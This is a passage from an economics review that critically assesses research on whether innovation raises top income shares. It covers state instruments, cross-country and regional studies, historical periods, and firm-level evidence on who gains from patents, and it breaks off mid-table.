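The most serious objection remains that a committee seat may enrich local business owners directly, through building or defence contracts. To address this, Aghion and colleagues control for the federal money each state receives for highways and the military. They chose these categories because records of the committee's grants from 2008 to 2010 show that the main recipients were infrastructure, research, education and the military.

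This answers only part of the objection. Highways are only one kind of infrastructure, and a grant for a port or a water system could enrich local contractors just as well. Three years of records from the end of the period are also weak evidence of where the money went in the 1980s.

Another doubt is whether three years is long enough for a new senator to obtain money, a laboratory to spend it, and someone to apply for a patent. Aghion and colleagues answer that funding changes as soon as the committee's membership does, that public research quickly stimulates private research, and that grants often reward projects that are already complete. The last point is weak because a grant cannot cause an invention that already exists, although it may free up money for the next one.

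The estimate would also probably fail a stricter significance test. The F-statistic, which measures how strongly committee seats predict innovation, is 14.2. This is above the traditional minimum of 10, but econometricians have since shown that the usual tests can mislead at such values when there is only one instrument, and the estimate is only 2.4 standard errors from zero.

The standard errors may also be too small. For the instrumented estimates, Aghion and colleagues allow a state's unexplained ups and downs to be correlated over only two years, because they find no significant correlation beyond that. In the ordinary regression, they also try a more cautious method that allows correlation across all years, and the standard error grows by about half. If it grew as much in the instrumented regression, the committee estimate would no longer be statistically significant.

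### Knowledge from other states

The second instrument relies on patent citations instead of politics. Inventors build on earlier inventions, and their citations show which states those came from. Suppose that in the late 1970s Oregon's inventors mostly cited patents from California, while Indiana's mostly cited patents from Ohio. A later surge of invention in California should then help Oregon's inventors more than Indiana's.

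Aghion and colleagues turn this into a number in three steps:

1. For each state, they take the citations in its patents from 1975 to 1978 and calculate what fraction went to each other state. They do this separately for cited patents that were three years old, four years old and so on up to ten.
2. For each later year, they multiply these fractions by the amount of innovation in the other states three to ten years earlier.
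3. They add up the results and divide by the population of the other states.

The top 1% share in Oregon is unlikely to have caused patents in California years before, so reverse causation is not much of a concern. But two states with similar industries may both benefit from a rise in demand. If people everywhere buy more computers, computer makers in both states will get richer and probably invent more. Aghion and colleagues therefore control for GDP per person in the states whose patents a state cites, and for innovation in states with a similar mix of manufacturing.

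This instrument gives an elasticity of 0.168 for citations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.24, which is narrower than the interval from committee seats. It also predicts innovation much better than committee seats do, with an F-statistic of 41. Using both instruments together gives an elasticity of 0.163.

The test of whether the two instruments are consistent gives a p-value of 0.42, but the committee estimate is so imprecise that the test could easily miss a large bias in it. The spillover estimate is therefore the stronger evidence. Its main weakness is that a boom in California may enrich Oregonians who own shares in Californian companies, even without any innovation in Oregon.

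### Why are the instrumented estimates so much larger?

The instrumented elasticities are more than three times the ordinary regression estimate of 0.049. Aghion and colleagues attribute the gap to changes that raise top incomes but discourage innovation. For example, if an established firm wins protection from competitors by lobbying, its owners get richer and it has less need to innovate. Such changes make the ordinary estimate too low, but an instrument should filter them out. In support, they report that lobbying goes with higher top income shares and fewer patents. Errors in measuring innovation would also lower the ordinary estimate.

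A less favourable explanation is that the instruments affect top incomes directly. With one instrument, the estimate is a ratio:

estimated elasticity = effect of a seat on log(top share) / effect of a seat on log(innovation)

Suppose the true elasticity is 0.05 and a committee seat raises innovation by 10%. The added innovation then raises the top share by about 0.5%. If the seat also brings building contracts that raise the top share by another 1%, the total increase is 1.5%, and the estimated elasticity is 0.15, three times the true value. A fairly small direct effect can therefore produce the whole gap.

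The committee estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from the ordinary estimate of 0.049, which lies within its confidence interval. The spillover estimate's interval excludes 0.049, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between those two estimates. The true elasticity could reasonably be anywhere between the ordinary and the instrumented estimates.

### The top 1% and everyone else

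The effect is concentrated at the very top. The table shows the elasticity of several inequality measures with respect to citations, using the ordinary regressions in the 2016 draft and the final regressions with the committee instrument.

| Measure of inequality | Ordinary regression | Committee instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% share | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Top 10% share | 0.019 | 0.076 |
| Average share of the other nine percentiles in the top 10% | 0.011 | 0.033 |
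| Gini coefficient | −0.001 | −0.017 |
| Gini coefficient of the bottom 99% | −0.007 | −0.047 |

With the instrument, only the result for the top 1% is significant at the 5% level. The appendix almost certainly swaps the labels for 0.076 and 0.033. The top 10% is made up of the top 1% and the next 9%, so its elasticity should lie between theirs.

If the top 1% share rises while the overall Gini stays the same, incomes among the other 99% have become more equal. Aghion and colleagues calculate the Gini of the bottom 99% as (Gini − top share) / (1 − top share). With an overall Gini of 0.55, a rise in the top 1% share from 15% to 17% lowers the Gini of the bottom 99% from 0.47 to 0.46.

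They suggest that innovation may take profits from people who are merely well off. Several firms may share a market profitably until one of them invents something better. That firm's owner then joins the top 1%, and the other owners' incomes fall towards ordinary levels. This would explain the negative signs in the last row of the table, but the instrumented estimate there is not significant, so there may be no negative effect.

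### How long does the effect last, and whose innovation matters?

In the models, an innovation raises the top share only until rivals catch up. Using the committee instrument, Aghion and colleagues find an elasticity of 0.21 after two years, 0.14 after three and four years, 0.03 after five and zero after six. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.07 or more, so the exact timing is uncertain, but the estimates from ordinary regressions in the 2016 draft fade similarly. A temporary effect can still contribute to a lasting rise in inequality if the flow of innovations stays high, because new profits keep replacing those that imitation has eroded.

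It is less clear whether entrants or incumbents drive the effect. The 2016 draft counts a patent as entrant innovation if its owner first patented less than three years earlier, which is true of 17% of patents. When Aghion and colleagues include both kinds of innovation in the same regression, the elasticity for patent counts is 0.031 for entrants and almost zero for incumbents. But with a five-year limit and the final data, they find 0.006 for entrants and 0.019 for incumbents, and only the incumbent estimate is significant. When they measure innovation by citations, both kinds have a significant positive effect. The evidence therefore supports the prediction that both raise the top 1% share, but it doesn't show which has the larger effect.

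The results for even smaller groups bear on the claim by Jones and Kim that newcomers make incomes at the top more equal.

| Elasticity with respect to citations | Entrants | Incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% share | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| Top 0.01% share | 0.030 | 0.053 |

Subtracting the first row from the second shows how innovation is related to the fraction of the top 0.1%'s income that goes to the top 0.01%, a measure of inequality among the very rich. The difference is 0.017 for incumbents and 0.005 for entrants. Innovation by incumbents goes with more inequality within the top group, as Jones and Kim expect. They expect a negative number for entrants, but the estimate is close to zero. These are ordinary regressions, so they show only a correlation.

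### How much of the rise does innovation explain?

In the 2016 draft, Aghion and colleagues attribute 30% of the rise in California's top 1% share between 1980 and 2005 to innovation. Over those years the state's patents per inhabitant grew 3.1-fold, and its top share rose from 9.9% to 24.2%, or 2.44-fold. The draft's elasticity for patents, using the committee instrument, is 0.237. The explained fraction is:

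0.237 × log(3.1) / log(2.44) = 0.30

This is a fraction of the growth in the logarithm of the top share, not of the 14.3 percentage point increase. If patents had grown as they did and nothing else had changed, the top share would have risen to 13.0%, a rise equal to 21% of the actual increase. If everything except patents had changed, the share would have reached 18.5% instead of 24.2%, a shortfall equal to 40% of the increase. The effects multiply, so there is no single correct way to divide the increase among its causes.

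The choice of elasticity matters even more. The next table repeats the logarithmic calculation for California with other elasticity estimates. Citations per inhabitant grew 6.2-fold over the same years.

| Measure and method | Elasticity | Part of California's rise explained |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, ordinary regression | 0.031 | 4% |
| Patents, both instruments | 0.197 | 25% |
| Patents, committee instrument (2016 draft) | 0.237 | 30% |
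| Citations, ordinary regression | 0.049 | 10% |
| Citations, committee instrument | 0.185 | 38% |

In the 2016 draft, Aghion and colleagues attribute 24% of the average state's rise between 1980 and 2005 to innovation. Their more widely quoted figure of 17% comes from the 2015 draft and covers 1975 to 2010. The elasticity in that earlier draft was lower, at 0.17 according to The Journalist's Resource, and the figure for California was 22%, according to INSEAD Knowledge. All of these percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 2016 draft's elasticity of 0.237 runs from just below zero to 0.49, so innovation could explain anything from none of California's rise to about 60% of it.

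All of these calculations also take an elasticity estimated from differences between states and apply it to patent growth that the states had in common. The results would be wrong if firms everywhere began to patent inventions they would once have kept secret, because patents would then have grown faster than innovation. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge the problem but cite research that attributes the patent surge of the 1990s mainly to a real increase in innovation.

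Comparing states can also exaggerate innovation's effect on the country as a whole, because states compete with each other. If a Californian company takes customers from one in Ohio, the top income share may rise in California and fall in Ohio. National data do not clearly support the state results either. A study of 29 countries, summarized by the technology policy think tank ITIF (2019), finds that more patenting goes with a lower top 1% income share.

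### Innovation and social mobility

Innovation could raise top incomes and still make it easier for people to reach the top. To test this, Aghion and colleagues use commuting zones, which are groups of neighbouring counties where people live and work. The United States has 741 of them. The mobility data come from a study of tax records by the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues, who compared the incomes of people aged about 30 in 2011 and 2012 with their parents' incomes between 1996 and 2000.

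Children from poor families do better in zones with more innovation, especially by entrants. Aghion and colleagues find that the chance of moving from the poorest fifth to the richest fifth has an elasticity of 0.111 with respect to entrants' citations and 0.075 for incumbents'. If entrants' citations per inhabitant double, a chance of 8% becomes 8.6%. When both kinds of innovation are in the same regression for the average income rank of children from poorer families, the elasticity is 0.019 for entrants and 0.006 for incumbents, and only the entrants' estimate is significant, at the 10% level.

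In the 2016 draft, the link is strongest for children from the poorest fifth, weakens for those who start higher up, and disappears for those from the second-richest fifth.

The evidence on mobility is weaker than the evidence on top incomes. The mobility data allow only a single comparison between places, so the regression cannot remove permanent differences between them, and there is no instrument. Innovative places may have better schools or more stable families. Aghion and colleagues control for school spending and the size of manufacturing, but they cannot control for every such difference.

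The data also assign people to the place where they grew up. Someone who leaves a small town in Mississippi and founds a company in San Francisco counts towards mobility in Mississippi. Aghion and colleagues point out that this should hide some of the link.

The outcome differs somewhat from the one in the model, where a worker's child becomes the owner of a firm. The richest fifth includes many nurses, engineers and managers, and very few people ever get a patent. Most of the extra mobility probably comes from well-paid jobs in places where new companies are growing.

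### Where lobbying is heavy

If established firms can use political influence to block newcomers, innovation should raise mobility less where lobbying is heavy. There are no good figures for lobbying by place, because most of it happens in Washington. Aghion and colleagues instead estimate it by dividing each industry's national lobbying spending among places according to where its workers are.

The draft divides 352 metropolitan areas into two equal groups by this measure of lobbying. Entrant innovation is associated with significantly higher mobility only in the group with less lobbying. Innovation by incumbents has no significant link with mobility in either group. However, a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ, and the draft does not report a direct test of the difference.

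For top incomes, the draft tests the difference directly, using data on states between 1998 and 2008. The link between innovation and the top 1% share weakens as lobbying increases, and it turns negative in the states with the most lobbying. More lobbying is also associated with a higher top 1% share. These results fit the model, in which inventors earn nothing from blocked inventions and protected firms keep their profits.

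The measure of lobbying depends entirely on which industries a place has. A place counts as having "heavy lobbying" if many people there work in industries that lobby a lot, whether or not local firms have ever blocked a competitor. Those industries may differ in other ways, such as how much they patent or how they share profits with employees. The results are consistent with lobbying protecting established firms, but they cannot separate the effect of lobbying from that of the industries themselves.

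## Does the link hold in other countries and earlier periods?

The study of 29 countries that ITIF summarized contradicts the results for American states. *Innovation and Income Inequality* (Benos and Tsiachtsiras, 2019) applies the method of Aghion and colleagues to national data from 1979 onwards and finds that the top 1% share falls when patenting rises. ITIF puts the fall at 2.4% for every 10% increase in patents. But a version from four months earlier, *Innovation and Inequality* (Benos and Tsiachtsiras, 2018), found that innovation raised the top share in a sample of 32 countries.

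### Why did the sign change?

Both versions use country and year effects and control for GDP per person, unemployment, government consumption, credit and population growth. The table compares their elasticities of the top 1% share.

| Measure and method | 2018 version | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, ordinary regression | 0.032 | −0.023 |
| Citations, royalty instrument | 0.252 | −0.081 |
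| Patents, ordinary regression | 0.012 | −0.050 |
| Patents, royalty instrument | 0.033 | −0.247 |

A change in how the economists measure citations probably matters more to the reversal than the three extra countries in the 2018 sample (Finland, Indonesia and Zimbabwe), which are unlikely to explain it. In 2018 they divided a country's citations by its number of patents as well as by its population, while in 2019 they divided by population alone. Suppose a country of constant population goes from 100 patents with 300 citations to 200 patents with 400 citations. Its innovation rises by a third on the 2019 measure but falls by a third on the 2018 measure, because the average patent now has two citations instead of three. If the country's top income share fell over the same years, this would be evidence that innovation lowers inequality on the 2019 measure, but that it raises inequality on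 the 2018 measure.

The 2018 version also counts patents differently from the 2019 version. It counts the patents that each national office granted, wherever the inventor lived. That puts South Africa ahead of Switzerland and Sweden, because the count reflects where companies seek protection more than where people invent. The 2019 version uses only patents from the European Patent Office and assigns them to the inventor's country. This is better, but the office opened only in the late 1970s, so some of the early growth came from inventors who switched to it from national offices.

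One result in the 2018 version already had the opposite sign. For patent applications by a country's own residents, the ordinary regression gives a highly significant elasticity of −0.100. With the instrument, the elasticity is +0.210.

The instrument in both versions is the money that foreigners pay a country for the use of its patents, trademarks and other intellectual property. Benos and Tsiachtsiras argue that these royalties reflect the quality of a country's inventions and, because they come from abroad, should affect domestic incomes only through innovation. This is hard to accept, because royalties go to the owners of intellectual property, many of whom are rich, and so can raise top incomes directly. Multinational companies also choose where to collect royalties partly for tax reasons, and the sample includes Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The 2019 version uses royalties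 from three years after the innovation (the 2018 version uses one year), so the instrument is partly a result of the innovation it is supposed to influence.

The 2.4% figure depends on this instrument. In the 2019 data, 10% more royalties are associated with 1.3% more patents and, by implication, a top share about 0.32% lower. Dividing the change in the top share by the change in patents gives the elasticity of −0.247. The F-statistic is 8.9, below even the traditional minimum of 10. The 2018 version reports how strongly royalties predict innovation but not in which direction, so readers cannot tell whether royalties' link to patents or to the top share changed sign.

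The other estimates in the 2019 version are smaller. With 10% more patents, the top share is 0.5% lower in the ordinary regression and 0.9% lower with an instrument based on knowledge from other countries. Both estimates are less certain than they look, because the standard error in the ordinary regression grows by more than half when Benos and Tsiachtsiras allow for correlation within each country over time, and they do not make this adjustment for the instrumented estimates.

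The 2019 version lists the United States among eight countries where citations per person rose and the top 1% share of income fell between 1995 and 2010. But in the usual tax-based series, the American share rose over those years.

The 2019 version measures innovation better, but a result that reverses under such changes is inconclusive. The ordinary estimates for citations are also small in both versions. If citations per person doubled, a top share of 15% would rise to 15.3% by the 2018 estimate and fall to 14.8% by the 2019 one.

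Other cross-country studies also disagree. Benos and Tsiachtsiras describe two that use European patent applications and samples of European countries over nearly the same years, 2005 to 2014 and 2003 to 2014. One finds that patenting reduces inequality, while the other finds that patenting increases it. The study that finds a reduction also finds that R&D spending increases inequality, so its result depends on how innovation is measured.

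### European regions

Regional studies more often find that innovation raises inequality. *Innovation and spatial inequality in Europe and USA* (Lee and Rodríguez-Pose, 2013) compares up to 93 European regions between 1995 and 2001 with up to 70 American cities between 1996 and 2009. It measures inequality by the Gini coefficient of wages among people who work more than 15 hours a week. It finds that more patenting goes with higher inequality in Europe. It finds no overall link in the American cities, although patents in information technology go with higher inequality there.

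The European effect is tiny. Doubling patents per person raises the Gini by about 0.003, from a typical level of 0.33. Its sign also depends on the controls. The link is slightly negative without GDP per person and unemployment, and becomes significantly positive only when GDP is included. Lee and Rodríguez-Pose suggest that innovation promotes growth, which reduces inequality, while also raising inequality in other ways. If so, controlling for GDP removes one of the ways innovation affects wages, so the positive estimate is only part of the total effect.

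Wage surveys also leave out profits and capital gains, so this study provides little evidence about the top 1%. *Brains and gains* (De Palo, Karagiannis and Raab, 2018), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is more relevant. According to Benos and Tsiachtsiras, it finds that innovation in European regions raises top income shares but lowers overall inequality. The pattern is similar in American states, where the top share rises and the Gini hardly changes.

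Two more recent European studies look at jobs and the labour share rather than the top 1%. The Kiel Institute's *Innovation Creates Jobs but Can Increase Inequality* reports on a study of patents and employment in 272 regions between 2011 and 2021. The study found that innovation created more jobs than it replaced, but highly skilled workers and those in science and engineering gained most. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, find that the labour share falls by 0.5 to 1.6% when a region's AI innovation doubles. A lower labour share often means higher top incomes, since the rich own most capital.

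Benos and Tsiachtsiras suggest in the 2019 version that innovation raises inequality in regional data and lowers it in national data. This is plausible because regional data, like data on American states, include high earners who move in but miss gains and losses elsewhere. But their own 2018 results also came from national data and had the opposite sign, so this pattern is only a possibility.

### Four periods compared

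Long periods of technological change provide another test of whether the link is general. The table shows annual productivity growth, measured by output per worker for Britain and output per hour for the United States. The American top income shares come from tax returns and exclude capital gains.

| Period | Productivity growth | Top 1% income share |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1780–1840 | 0.6% | No tax-based estimate |
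| United States, 1880–1940 | about 2% | About 18% in 1913, 16% in 1940 |
| United States, 1947–1973 | 2.8% | Fell from about 11% to 8% |
| United States, 1979–2019 | 1.9% | Rose from 8.0% to 17.6% |

Productivity growth and the top income share have no simple relation across these periods. Productivity grew fastest between 1940 and 1979, when the top share was low and falling. It grew more slowly from 1913 to 1940 and after 1979, at similar rates in both periods, although the top share fell in the first and rose in the second.

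### Engels' pause in Britain

The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. Over the next 60 years, real wages rose faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%.

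Allen argues that the new technology needed a great deal of capital. Machines, factories and railways were profitable but scarce, so the rate of profit rose and profits took a growing share of national income. In this account, capitalists saved and invested part of their profits, and by the middle of the century this had raised capital per worker enough for wages to grow along with productivity.

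The pause had causes besides technology. Britain's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, which held wages down, and wars with France and tariffs on imported grain made food more expensive. The economic historian Gregory Clark's wage series also grows faster than the one Allen uses, which would make the pause shorter and milder. Allen's figures divide income between wages, profits and rents, so they suggest that the top 1% gained but do not measure by how much.

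### The United States from 1880 to 1940

Much better data exist for the United States from 1880 to 1940. In *The Rise of American Ingenuity*, Akcigit, Grigsby and Nicholas (2017) match patents to individual records from six censuses in that period. Their earlier presentation, *The Birth of American Ingenuity* (2016), puts the sample at 63,515 inventors and 380,338 patents. In a VoxEU column, they note that the top 1% of families received about the same share of income in the late 1920s as in the 2010s.

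The inequality analysis covers 48 states in 1940, the first year the census asked about income. It relates each state's wage inequality that year to its average patents per person between 1920 and 1940. One measure of inequality is the 90/10 ratio, the wage that only a tenth of earners exceed divided by the wage that only a tenth fall below. The ratio averaged 12.3 across the states and was 2.2 lower in states where patenting was one standard deviation higher.

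Much of this difference reflects farming, because agricultural states had few patents and very unequal wages. When Akcigit and colleagues control for the shares of employment in agriculture and manufacturing, the difference in the 90/10 ratio shrinks from 2.2 to 0.8. The difference in the Gini coefficient, which averaged 0.44, shrinks from 0.030 to 0.010 and is no longer statistically significant.

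The top 1% share, by contrast, has a U-shaped relation with patenting. It falls as patenting rises among the less inventive states, but rises with patenting among the most inventive, such as New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts. The U also appears in tax data, which include income from capital, and when Akcigit and colleagues leave out people who work in finance. There is no U for the top 10% share, and it begins to appear only above the top 5%.

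In the abstract of the January 2017 version, Akcigit and colleagues describe an "inverted-U shaped relationship between inequality and innovation", which would mean that inequality first rises with innovation and then falls. This looks like a mistake, because they report a U for the top 1% share in both the 2016 presentation and the June 2017 draft, and the draft's description of the individual states fits only a U.

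The right-hand side of the U agrees with the modern evidence from American states, but it is much weaker evidence of causation. It compares different states in a single year, so anything that made New York both rich and inventive could produce the same pattern. Akcigit and colleagues use research contracts from the Second World War as an instrument for the effect of patents on economic growth, but they have none for their effect on inequality and make no causal claim about it.

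They also find more social mobility in inventive states, measured as the percentage of people with a low-skilled father who had a high-skilled occupation themselves. The fitted line gives 1.6% for a state with one patent a year per 10,000 residents and 3.3% for a state with six. The link weakens by about a third when they control for the mix of occupations, but it remains significant. They could not follow individuals from one census to the next, so they knew a father's occupation only for people who still lived with him. The measure therefore leaves out adults who had left home, perhaps for a better job.

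Inventors made up 0.02% of the people in these data, so even if all of them had been in the top 1%, they would have been 2% of that group. If innovation raised the top income share in the most inventive states, most of the gain probably went to owners, managers and investors.

### The postwar decades

The years from 1947 to 1973 are the hardest to reconcile with a general law that innovation concentrates income. American productivity grew by 2.8% a year, and jet travel, television and computers came into use, yet the top 1%'s share of income fell. Western Europe and Japan grew even faster, and their top income shares were also low.

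Most of the fall in the American top 1% share came before the boom. The share dropped from about 16% in 1940 to about 11% in 1945, during a war in which the government controlled wages and raised taxes steeply. That drop was much too fast to come from a gradual change in technology, but why the share stayed low afterwards still needs explaining.

Several institutions probably limited how much of an American company's success went to its executives and best-paid employees in the mid-twentieth century. About a third of American employees belonged to unions in the mid-1950s, and many large companies set pay by fixed scales. High schools and universities expanded quickly, so the supply of educated workers kept up with demand and their pay did not rise much faster than other workers' pay. Very high tax rates on top incomes may also have contributed.

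The kind of innovation may have mattered too. Patents per American were nearly flat until the early 1980s, so if patents measure innovation well, Aghion and colleagues would predict the low and stable top income share of those years. Productivity could still grow quickly because firms were spreading older inventions, such as the electric motor and the assembly line, across the economy. In Europe and Japan, many firms were copying American methods. Firms that adopt a widely known technology earn smaller innovation rents than the firm that introduced it, so such growth should benefit owners less.

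However, if patents did miss much of the technological progress of the 1950s and 1960s, they are a doubtful measure of innovation in other periods too. If they didn't, innovation explains only a small part of postwar growth. Either way, the postwar record shows that technology can advance quickly without the top income share rising. Innovation may still have pushed the top share up, with unions, schools and taxes outweighing its effect.

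### Do technologies first widen and then narrow inequality?

Some economists see these periods as stages of a cycle. In their theories, a major new technology raises inequality at first because few people can use it, and inequality falls as everyone else learns how.

Francesco Caselli set out one version in the 1999 paper "Technological Revolutions". Workers who can learn to use a new type of machine more cheaply switch to it first. Investors then move capital towards these workers because it earns more there. This leaves the other workers with less equipment, so their wages can fall in absolute terms.

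For example, 100 workers share 10,000 units of capital equally. Each worker's output is the square root of the capital they use, and their wage is half their output, so everyone earns 5. Then a new machine raises output by half for anyone who can operate it, and 20 workers learn how. Capital moves until it earns the same return everywhere, which gives each of the 20 workers 180 units and each of the others 80. The 20 now earn 10.1 each, while the others' wage falls from 5 to 4.5. Once everyone has learned to operate the machine, capital is divided equally again and everyone earns 7.5.

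Caselli's theory also implies that a new machine narrows the gap from the start if it is easier to use than the old one, as the assembly line was for many workers.

In Oded Galor and Daniel Tsiddon's 1997 paper "Technological Progress, Mobility, and Economic Growth", a person's earnings depend on ability and on know-how inherited from parents, which is useful only in the parents' industry. A major invention makes ability more valuable and inherited know-how less so. Inequality rises, but so does mobility, because able children leave their parents' industry for the new one. Later, as the technology becomes easier to use, inequality falls, but earnings depend more on parents again. This could explain why Akcigit and colleagues find more mobility in inventive states.

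Britain fits the cycle quite well, since wages lagged until about 1840 and then caught up. The American record fits only loosely. Inequality was high in the early age of electricity and fell once the technology had spread, but the sudden drop during the war does not look like the result of gradual learning. The widening since 1980 has lasted more than 40 years. Supporters can reply that computing keeps producing new technologies before workers have adapted to the last one. But the theory sets no length for a cycle, so it is difficult to prove wrong.

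These theories are also mainly about wages, so they can explain the gap between programmers and typists better than the gap between the top 1% and programmers. For the very top, the more relevant mechanism is that innovators' rents shrink as others imitate them.

### France and Japan

Computers and the internet reached all rich countries at about the same time, yet top income shares rose by very different amounts. In tax-based series, the top 1% share rose from about 8% in the early 1980s to about 11% in the 2010s in France, and from about 7% in 1980 to just under 10% in 2010 in Japan, while the American share more than doubled.

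From 1978 to 2015, France and Japan averaged more European patents per person than the United States, but their top 1% received a smaller share of income. The averages that Benos and Tsiachtsiras report work out at roughly 34 European patents a year per million people in the United States, 55 in France and 59 in Japan. The top 1% received 15.9% of income in the United States, 9.8% in France and 9.6% in Japan. French inventors are more likely to seek a European patent because Europe is their home market, but that does not apply to Japanese inventors.

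Patents per person therefore cannot explain why the United States is so much more unequal at the top. Institutions are a more likely reason. In the 2019 regressions, when government consumption is higher by one percentage point of GDP, the top share is about 2.3% lower, a difference the same size as that associated with 28% more patents. This is only a correlation, but it fits the French case, since France's government consumes a considerably larger share of GDP than the American government does. Collective bargaining also covers most French employees, and large Japanese companies have traditionally promoted executives from within and paid them far less than American companies do.

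Jones and Kim attribute France's smaller rise in top income inequality partly to more creative destruction. A simpler possibility is that France and Japan used the same technology as the United States but owned less of the most profitable part. The companies that came to dominate software, online search and social media were mostly American, so when a French firm pays for their services, the profit goes largely to American founders and shareholders. Japan's successful inventions came mostly from large electronics and car makers, where no single founder owned a stake comparable to those of Silicon Valley founders.

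## Who receives the gains from an invention?

Data on states and countries can show that patents and high incomes rise together, but not who gets the money when an invention succeeds. To find that out, economists have linked patent records to the tax records of firms and their employees. They can then trace the gains from a single patent to owners, managers, inventors and other workers, and check whether the people who gain are in the top 1%.

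### A first patent at a small American firm

*Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) studies only firms that applied for a patent, because firms with good inventions probably differ from other firms in many ways besides holding patents. It compares firms whose applications the US patent office accepted at its first decision with firms whose applications it rejected. The office accepts about 8% of the applications in the sample at this stage, though rejected applicants can revise and try again. Among firms that applied in the same year and technical field, size and productivity do not predict the decision, and the accepted and rejected firms had developed similarly before it. Later differences between them are therefore probably due to the decision.

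Kline and colleagues study 9,732 firms that applied for their first patent between late 2000 and 2010. The median firm had 17 employees, and none had revenue above $100 million. Because most patents are worth little, the researchers use share-price reactions to the patents of publicly traded companies to predict each application's value from what was known when the firm filed it. For the four-fifths of applications with the lowest predicted value, acceptance has no detectable effect on the firm or its workers.

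For the top fifth, acceptance raises the firm's surplus (wages plus profit before interest, taxes and depreciation) by about $12,400 a year per employee. Wages rise by $3,700 per employee, so workers get 29 cents of each extra dollar and most of the rest goes to the owners. The 90% confidence interval for the workers' share is wide, from 10 to 57 cents. The firms also hire more people and grow by about 22%.

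The workers' part is very unevenly divided. The groups in the table overlap.

| Employees | Change in average annual earnings |
|---|---|
| Best-paid quarter of the firm | +$8,100 |
| Other three-quarters | None detectable |
| Inventors | +$16,900 |
| Everyone except inventors | +$2,200 |
| Men | +$5,900 |
| Women | None detectable |
| Those who have stayed since the application year | +$7,800 |
| New hires | None detectable |

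The pay of company officers, who are mostly senior managers, rises by enough to account for the whole increase in wages. In a firm with 17 employees, the officers often own the business too, so some of the workers' 29 cents probably goes to owners. But among employees who stayed, those who had been in the second-best-paid quarter of the firm also gained.

Kline and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of replacing experienced employees. These employees know things about the firm's products that a new hire would have to learn, so the firm pays more to keep them. The researchers estimate that replacing one costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year. The groups whose pay rises most also become less likely to leave, which supports this explanation.

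### How Finnish firms divide the gains

*On the Returns to Invention within Firms* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2018) uses Finnish records from 1988 to 2012 on patents, incomes and the intelligence tests that men take during military service. It matches each inventor, and each of the inventor's coworkers, with a man of similar age, education and test scores who works at a firm of similar size but has never invented anything or worked with an inventor. It then compares how the two men's pay changed around the time of the patent application.

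| Group | Rise in pay after the application | Part of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors | 5% | 7.9% |
| Entrepreneurs | 28% | 44.6% |
| White-collar workers, including managers | 2% | 21.8% |
| Blue-collar workers | 2% | 25.7% |

Blue-collar workers receive a quarter of the gain because there are so many of them, even though each gets little. Inventors receive less than a tenth. Their pay had already risen by about 4% in the years before the patent application, perhaps because firms reward promising work early. Entrepreneurs' pay was unusually low a few years before the application, which may mean they gave up income to finance the invention.

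An entrepreneur in this study is someone who owns at least half of the company and pays into the pension scheme for entrepreneurs. The table therefore leaves out ordinary shareholders, such as those of the phone maker Nokia. It also covers only wages, not the profits that owners take in other forms. Owners as a whole probably receive more than 44.6% of the gains.

However, the 28% estimate depends on observations with no record of the firm's size, most of which come from small firms. When Aghion and colleagues drop these observations, the estimate falls to about 13% and is no longer statistically significant. If the rise were 13%, entrepreneurs would get only about a quarter of the total gain.

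Both studies find that owners gain much more than inventors. Ordinary workers gain a little in the Finnish study but have no detectable gain in the American one. Collective agreements set pay for most Finnish employees, which could explain the difference, but the two studies also cover different kinds of firms and measure the gains differently.

### What happens to workers when a rival innovates?

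An innovating company takes some of its profits from competitors, whose employees can lose income as a result. Green, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers*, measure these losses with earnings records for 780,000 Americans who worked at publicly traded companies. They measure a company's innovation by valuing its patents from the reaction of its share price, then dividing by its assets. They measure rivals' innovation the same way, using all other companies in the industry. The table shows what happens over the next five years when innovation is one standard deviation higher.

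| Outcome | Own firm innovates more | Rivals innovate more |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profits | +5.6% | −4.1% |
| Average worker's earnings | +0.8% | −1.2% |
| Earnings of the best-paid 5% in the industry | +2.6% | −4.0% |

Workers' earnings rise by 0.14% when their own firm's innovation raises its profits by 1%, but fall by 0.29% when a rival's innovation lowers their firm's profits by 1%. Green and colleagues attribute the difference to hiring and job loss, because a growing firm shares its gains with new employees while a shrinking firm's losses fall on its existing workers. The earnings losses also last longer. After ten years they are still 1.2%, while the gains have shrunk to 0.6%.

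Well-paid workers are the most exposed to innovation by rival firms. When it increases, the chance of losing a job involuntarily within five years rises by 1.87 percentage points for high earners and 0.70 points for lower-paid workers. The data do not record why people leave, so Green and colleagues count a job change or a spell out of work as involuntary if earnings also drop sharply. Some high earners lose far more than the average loss of 4%. In the model accompanying these estimates, high earners would give up several percent of their yearly consumption to avoid a subsidy for innovation that displaces existing firms. Many lower-paid workers would benefit from the subsidy because it would give them more chances to move to a better job.

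This is good evidence for the displacement that Jones and Kim expect to limit top incomes. But it concerns well-paid employees and leaves out the self-employed and business owners' profits. The effect of innovation across a whole industry is also less clear than it appears from the table. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues found in an earlier version of the research, *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk* (2020), that more innovation in an industry went with higher earnings for its top workers. The total gains of the winners at the top may therefore exceed the losses of the losers.

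A technology that makes labour more productive can still hurt workers who are skilled at the old way of working. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) find in *Technology and Labor Displacement* that such technologies raise total wages in the affected groups mostly by creating jobs. New workers earn more, but those already in the job earn less, especially if they are older, better paid and in white-collar work.

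### What do the top 1% do for a living?

*Jobs and Income Growth of Top Earners* (Bakija, Cole and Heim, 2012) uses the occupations Americans write on their tax returns to divide the income of the top 1% by occupation. The next table shows the share of all US income, excluding capital gains, that goes to members of the top 1% in each occupation.

| Occupation of people in the top 1% | 1979 | 2005 |
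|---|---|---|
| Executives, managers and supervisors outside finance | 3.7% | 6.4% |
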